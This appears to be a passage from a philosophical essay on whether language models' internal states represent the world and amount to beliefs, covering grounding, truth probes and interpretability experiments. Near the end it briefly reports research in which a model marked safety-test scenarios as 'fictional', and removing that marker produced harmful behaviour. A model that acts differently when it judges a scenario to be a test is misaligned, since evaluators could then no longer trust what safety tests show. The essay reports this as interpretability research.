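Ordinary text makes the choice harder to avoid, because people write things that aren't true. Suppose a myth about a famous building appears in most texts that mention the subject. A network that predicts the myth will do better in training than one that predicts the truth. Its predictions succeed because they match what people write, whether or not it is true. Training on text alone therefore seems to favour contents about words.

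Emily Bender and Alexander Koller support a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable, and a very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in their messages. Eventually it answers one of them convincingly in the other's place. But it has never encountered a coconut, so it seems to have no way to connect the word "coconut" with coconuts.

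Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how a network's vectors could be about things in the world independently of anyone's interpretation. They distinguish five relations that writers call "grounding". A representation of dogs might be connected to actual dogs, to images of dogs, to other words such as "pet", to what another speaker means by "dog", or to a store of facts about dogs. Only the first, referential grounding, solves their problem, because the others connect representations to more representations. Adding cameras doesn't automatically solve it either, because even complete recordings of what millions of people saw, heard and did are still representations.

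Coelho Mollo and Millière give a two-part argument that some language models already have referential grounding. The first part is that text carries information about the world, because people who deal with things like coconuts write about them. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have learned the word from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as a further link in the chain through which words are passed on.

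The second part concerns function. Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting the next token a model's proximate function, which doesn't involve the world. But many models then undergo reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank the model's answers by criteria that typically include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and training adjusts the language model to score well with the second model. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the language model acquires the ultimate function of producing true statements. A false statement then fails to fulfil that function, even if the model makes false statements often.

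They are more tentative about models without this training. They suggest that examples in a prompt may set a temporary standard that involves the world, and that learning to predict moves may give an Othello network the function of predicting which moves are legal. But they deny that CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, has referential grounding, because nothing in its training gave it a function of this kind.

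### Whether approval can supply a function

Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises a difficulty for grounding a model's states through other people's words. A model's state may correlate with the word "coconut", but people often use that word when there are no coconuts around, including when they talk about past, possible or fictional ones. The appeal to testimony partly answers this, because a person's thoughts about uranium don't correlate with nearby uranium either. But that person also has many thoughts whose contents don't come from testimony, and on a tracking theory these may help to explain how she can learn from what others say. A text-only model may have nothing comparable.

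A more serious problem for the argument from human feedback is that the reward depends on approval. The monkeys benefited only from true alarms, but if people approve of 100 answers, of which 90 are true and 10 are convincing falsehoods, all 100 bring the same reward. On a theory like Millikan's, the training seems to give the model the function of producing answers that people will accept as true.

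Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the people doing the ranking were told to reward truth, so the purpose of the training was truth. But that function would come from the designers' intentions, as a fuel gauge's does. Such a function may be enough to make misrepresentation possible, but it is hard to see how it would give the vectors meaning independently of human interpreters, which was the original problem.

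The objection is weaker when success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Felix Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated room. The agent first learned the names of unfamiliar objects and was then rewarded for carrying out instructions such as "pick up a dax". Its reward depended on the object, at least within the simulation, and not on convincing anyone that it had picked up the dax. On a theory based on function, that is a good reason to say that the agent's states are about objects.

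Even if training gives a model's answers the function of being true, that doesn't determine what its internal states represent. A vector might help produce true answers about Paris by tracking Paris, or by tracking the sentences in which "Paris" occurs. To tell which it tracks, we need to know how the vector contributes to the answers.

### Maps of the world and maps of text

Iwan Williams considers whether structural correspondence could provide the missing connection, and discusses several examples. In an early language model, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared three language models' vectors for colour terms with a standard map of perceived colours, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found directions in activation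 space that match the order of historical events and the locations of places.

These results don't show that the vectors represent colours, times or places, because some correspondence exists between any two sets of the same size. Like Shea, Williams requires that the system exploit the correspondence, so that its success at some task depends on how closely the two structures match.

A correspondence between a network's vectors and the world could be a coincidence or a by-product of another correspondence. For example, red is more like orange than like green, and people may also mention red and orange together more often than red and green. If so, vectors that match the patterns of words will also match the colours, even if only the match with words explains the network's predictions.

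An intervention could help separate these explanations. Researchers might move a city's vector elsewhere on the network's apparent map, then ask about distances, time zones and routes that the training texts never mention. If all the answers changed as they would if the city had moved, the network would be using the map's structure and not just separate facts about which words go together. But to conclude that the map represents places, we would also have to show that the task requires answers that are correct about places, not just answers that resemble what people would write. Williams thinks it is a real empirical possibility that text-only models represent the world, provided they can have tasks of this kind.

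### Convergence between networks

If networks with different designs and training data arrive at the same structure, the best explanation might seem to be that the structure comes from the world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They measured how similarly two networks arrange the same items. Suppose one network's vectors for a cat and a dog have a similarity of 0.9, and its vectors for a cat and a car have a similarity of 0.2. If another network gives 0.8 and 0.3, the two arrangements are close. Huh and colleagues found that larger and more capable networks arrange items more similarly, even when one processes images and the other text.

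Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that this kind of agreement doesn't determine content. It leaves Fodor's disjunction problem unsolved, and it can't show when a vector is wrong. For example, two copies of an outdated bus timetable agree perfectly, but both give the wrong times. They allow a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data.

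The measurements may also exaggerate the agreement. Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues proved in 2026 that the number of possible spurious correlations grows as networks get larger. A larger network can therefore seem to agree more with other networks just by chance. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, although some local, task-related ones remained.

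Landau and Keren recommend studying what activations do in particular tasks. Neural stitching, a technique that Baker and colleagues describe, partly does this by feeding one network's activations into the later layers of another. If the second network still performs well, its later layers can use what the first network has computed. This is better evidence than finding that the two networks' activations are arranged similarly, but two networks that had learned the same myth could also pass the test.

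## Whether a network's internal state can take something to be so

A language model's activation vector for "Lyon is in France" may differ in some regular way from its vector for "Lyon is in Italy". Researchers could use such a difference to sort true sentences from false ones, but that wouldn't show that the network takes Lyon to be in France. The network might only be responding to how often people write "Lyon" and "France" together. Even if the difference followed the truth closely, it might only help the network predict what a well-informed writer would write next, which the network could do without taking any of it to be true.

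### Early searches for a truth signal

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, using examples like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes scored well. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the method did worse on sentences containing "not", which the original data lacked. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Training the probes on some negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

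Suppose a probe labels sentences true or false according to whether their subject and predicate usually go together, and ignores "not". If it is right about 80% of affirmative sentences, it will be right about only 20% of their negations, because it gives each negation the same label as the original. On an equal mixture of the two, it scores 50%, which is no better than guessing. By contrast, someone who accepts "Penguins cannot fly" is committed to rejecting "Penguins can fly".

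Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to find a truth signal without telling the probe which sentences were true. They looked for a signal that was consistent, which requires among other things that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1:

P(S) + P(not S) = 1

But many signals other than truth are consistent. A novel could put Lyon in Italy without contradicting itself, so "true in the novel" satisfies this rule as well as "true" does. "Most Westerners believe it" nearly satisfies it too. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method also gave unreliable results when they rephrased sentences with negations.

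In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a truth signal that would survive such changes. They also altered the supposed signal while a model judged sentences such as "Paris is in France", to test whether this affected its output. In some cases, though, the direction in activation space that separated true from false differed between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. One of their hypotheses was that models encode truth separately for different kinds of statement. These studies are evidence about particular models and probes, and they show why a high score on one set of sentences isn't enough to establish that a probe has found a truth signal.

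### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy. The signal should be right about most claims we would expect the network to get right, because attributing beliefs to a network is worthwhile only if its true beliefs help explain its success. Researchers can test this only on settled questions, where true claims also tend to be easy to check online and accepted by scientists. An accuracy test therefore can't show whether the signal tracks truth or one of these other properties.

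Coherence requires the signal to be consistent and to stay the same when a claim is reworded, as when "The cup is to the right of the dog" becomes "The dog is to the left of the cup". The signal should also work for combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but if a network's signal gives "even" a probability of 0.7, it should give "odd" 0.3.

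Uniformity means that the same decoding method should work for cities, numbers and job candidates. Finally, the network must use the signal as a belief to help determine its output. Suppose a model is advising someone on whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers push its vector for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the model uses the signal. This test is harder to apply than the one for Othello, because a liar and an honest adviser can use the same true belief to say different things, and nobody knows in general what a language model does with its beliefs, if it has any.

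Accuracy and use concern tracking, since they require a state to vary with the facts and guide behaviour. Coherence has more to do with truth-evaluable thought. It tests whether the signal depends on what a sentence expresses or only on its wording, and it requires some of the recombination Evans wanted and some of the inferential connections Brandom wanted.

Uniformity is mainly for our convenience, and Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement because without it we wouldn't know where to look for a network's next belief. If a network lacked uniformity, that would be evidence against its having a single truth signal, but not against its having beliefs. A system can also take things to be so without labelling any sentence as true. In Cummins's chess program, where a description was stored determined whether the program took it to be so, and no extra mark was needed.

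A state could meet all four standards by tracking what well-informed people accept. Herrmann and Levinstein set aside questions about reference, so their standards help us decide whether a state works like a belief, but not what the belief is about.

### From active concepts to attitudes

The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers look for a network's attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. Listing the concepts active in a network isn't enough, because if *kill* and *humans* are both active, the network may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Identifying a complete proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents banks as often refusing loans to a certain group may be representing this as a fact or as a goal.

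Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a separate program would use facts about a network's computations and surroundings to list the network's attitudes as they change. In his small example, a chess system's log contains the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move.

To write such a log, the program would need evidence about which concepts are active, how they combine and what attitude the network has to the result. The methods that Chalmers reviews supply some of this evidence. Jiahai Feng and colleagues used one probe to find people's names, another to find countries and a third to detect which name the network had bound to which country. Together, the probes could recover a proposition such as *Greg lives in Italy*. This is better evidence of predication than a single yes-or-no signal, because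 the parts can recur in other combinations. However, the network's only information about Greg came from a short invented description, and recovering the proposition doesn't show whether the network takes it to be a fact or part of a story.

Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which looks like drawing a consequence from a new belief. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", which anyone who thought the tower was in Rome could surely have done. Chalmers doubts that the method found a robust representation of the fact.

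Evidence about attitudes is the hardest to get. Researchers would have to show that the same content has different effects when the network believes it, wants it or merely supposes it. They would also need a theory of which effects go with which attitude, and Chalmers accepts that no complete theory exists. He thinks theories based on information work well for perception but less well for concepts like democracy, while theories based on use often leave content indeterminate. For this reason, he says, philosophers increasingly combine the two approaches.

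Chalmers avoids some disputes by allowing "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can then represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70. This puts the thermostat and the driver in the same category, which may be sensible for engineers but doesn't tell us whether a network does anything a thermostat doesn't. Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief and that disputes over which is the real one are partly verbal.

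### Concepts that a model is ready to report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a middle layer affects what the model produces. For each layer, they calculated:

J = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

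Here *h* is the activation vector at the middle layer, and *h*_final is the vector at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. J is a table of how much each number in *h*_final changes when each number in *h* changes slightly. Its entries are averages over a thousand prompts, so that J reflects what a state generally disposes the model to say rather than what the model says in one context. Combining J with the model's output step gives one direction in activation space for each token in the vocabulary.

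About 25 of these directions are typically active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that these directions make up. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, but it has a large effect on reasoning. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the J-space although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the researchers replace the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model's answer changes from 8 to 6.

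They then tested whether the J-space matters more than other directions that carry the same information. For 90 questions of this kind, they used average activations to find a direction for the unspoken step, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part typically held only 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept produced the expected new answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the outside part did so in 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also held the relevant J-space contents fixed. Most of what a probe for beliefs picks up may therefore have little effect on the model's reasoning.

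In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. The swap changed what the model reported and inferred, but not its more automatic responses to the language.

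Sometimes information appears in the J-space only when a task requires it. The model can break lines of text at the right width without any number appearing there. When someone asks the model how long a line is, numbers do appear, and altering them changes its answer from 46 to 65 but doesn't affect where it breaks lines.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues compare this with human consciousness. In their theory, a person becomes conscious of something when her brain makes it available to many processes at once, including speech. They interpret the line-length result as the same information passing from automatic use to wider access. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, so their results don't show that anything appears to it in Kriegel's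 sense.

### Whether availability makes the difference

Perhaps a network merely encodes a fact when it uses the fact for one routine purpose, and takes it to be so when it can report the fact and reason with it. The J-space experiments give this proposal some support. Replacing "France" with "China" can change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, so a single state is used in several kinds of inference. In 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected new answer ranked first 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled the swap's strength.

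But availability isn't sufficient for belief. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the J-space. The concept was available, but the model needn't have taken anything to be an orange. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that their method gives a list of concepts without showing how those concepts combine. *Spider*, *legs* and *eight* could all be active whether the model was representing spiders as having eight legs or as not having eight legs.

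A belief also doesn't have to be available in this way at every moment. The driver still believed that she had enough petrol while she was listening to the radio. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says in its summary of the findings that the J-space isn't involved in recalling simple facts. If so, a model can answer that Paris is the capital of France without using the J-space, even though this is about as good a candidate for a belief as it has. The boundary between tasks that use the J-space and tasks that don't isn't sharp, because suppressing the J-space barely affected scores on a multiple-choice exam but lowered them on a trivia quiz with open answers.

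A better proposal would require only that a fact *can* become available when it is needed to answer a question. That fits the driver, who would have thought about petrol if somebody had asked. It also fits the layered view, since the length of a line seems to go from routine to wider use without any new relation to the text.

The Spanish passage is harder to describe because, after the swap, the model's report suggests that it takes the passage to be French, but what it writes suggests Spanish. People can show a similar split. Dehaene and colleagues mention visual illusions that affect what people report seeing but don't necessarily affect their movements. We would normally say that the report expresses what the person thinks, and that something else guides her hand. We say this partly because her report is connected with her other reasons and plans. The model's report has at least some such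 connections, since its choice of author changed too.

### One vector and several theories

A language model might have a vector that is high when the prompt mentions Lyon or Marseille and low when it mentions Turin or Oslo. When the vector is high, the model would address letters for that city to France, and if researchers lowered it, the model would address them elsewhere. The vector might also be high for Geneva, so the model would address letters for Geneva to France.

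This vector varies with the city in the prompt. If Lyon became part of Italy tomorrow, though, a model that had stopped learning would still produce the same vector for Lyon. This limits how well the vector tracks which country a city is in, but a person who had missed the news would also still think Lyon was in France.

The table applies the theories to this case. The philosophers haven't discussed it themselves, so the verdicts are inferences from what they say elsewhere.

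| Theory | Does the vector represent the city as being in France? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske's theory of information | Strictly, no | The vector is high for Geneva too, so it never makes France certain |
| Millikan and Papineau | Yes, if training kept it because it led to correct answers about places | If matching people's texts was what counted, its content concerns texts |
| Shea | Yes, if its correlation with France explains how the model does its task | A correlation with patterns of words might explain this instead |
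| Buckner | Yes, if further correction would make it exclude Geneva | Content is what error correction would lead the state to indicate |
| Hutto and Myin | Not by itself | Training could give it at most a target, and content requires a practice of making claims |
| Brandom | Only if the model can answer for the claim and grasp what follows from it | A parrot can also respond reliably |
| Price | It e-represents this, and may i-represent it as well | Tracking France and having a role in inference are separate relations |
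| Kriegel | Objectively yes, subjectively only if a city appears to the model that way | A state can track something without presenting it |
| Egan | Yes, as a gloss | The description helps researchers explain how the model addresses letters |

For Millikan, a belief has to combine with desires and other beliefs, so a "yes" in the table doesn't make the vector a belief. We would also have to test whether the model meets Evans's requirement, which is that it can combine what stands for Lyon with what stands for other properties, and what stands for France with what stands for other cities. A single vector that is high or low may be only one part of the thought that Lyon is in France.

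### What experiments could settle

Researchers could test which correlate of France matters. Geneva is a French-speaking city outside France, so they could also try Brussels and Quebec City. If the vector were high for those cities too, it would probably be tracking French-speaking cities. To apply Buckner's theory, researchers could continue training the model and see whether the vector gradually stops being high for Geneva. To apply Millikan's and Shea's theories, they could compare models that learn from people's approval with models that learn from whether real letters arrive, since a letter's arrival doesn't depend on what anyone has written about Geneva.

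Researchers could also test the conditions for thought that concern structure and inference. If lowering the vector for Lyon changed how the model addressed letters but not what it said about Lyon's laws or its national football team, the vector would look more like a habit of addressing letters than a general representation of where Lyon is. They could also test whether the model withdraws a claim about Geneva when challenged, and whether it then corrects any claims that depended on it.

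No such result would show that the model is responsible for its claims in Brandom's sense, because he and his critics disagree about what responsibility requires. Hutto and Myin could accept every finding about the vector and still deny that its role makes it true or false. The tests also would not show whether anything appears to the model. Egan could agree that the vector's correlation with France explains the letters, but still say that researchers chose to call this correlation its content.

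### The best case for belief and the best case against it

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the common sceptical argument that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts the next word. They say this confuses what training rewarded with how the model succeeds. Natural selection rewarded people's ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so was useful. A model might likewise predict text better by keeping track of where cities are. The swaps of "France" and "China" strengthen this reply. If one change inside a model alters its answers about a capital, a language and a continent in the right way, a shared representation explains this better than a separate word association for each question.

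A sceptic can accept all of this and make a stronger objection. Mistaken people, liars and novelists all write text, and a good predictor has to anticipate each of them. It needs to track what is true, what is true in a novel and what most people believe. "True" might then be just one more label, which helps the model continue an encyclopedia as "true in the novel" helps it continue a novel. A state with that label could be accurate, coherent and widely used even if the model were no more committed to the encyclopedia than to the novel. Chalmers adds that a model whose answer changes with the wording of the question seems to make different judgements at different times and to have no stable belief.

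To meet this objection, defenders need evidence that a model treats some contents as describing its actual situation and others as pretence. Gurnee and colleagues report some suggestive evidence. After the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the J-space contained signs of the assistant's own reactions while the model was still reading a user's message. When the model played a different character, the J-space marked its responses as "fictional". In some safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" appeared there while the model handled an invented scenario, and removing them could produce harmful behaviour that had been absent.

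That last result comes closest to showing that a model took something to be so. The model behaved as if the scenario was fictional, and it could behave differently when researchers removed the internal state that marked it as fictional. The sceptic can reply that this marker only determined what kind of text the model produced. To test that reply, researchers could tell a model a story in which Turin is in France and then ask it to address a real letter to Turin. If it wrote "Italy" with the marker in place but "France" once they had removed it, the marker would account for much of the difference between supposing and believing.
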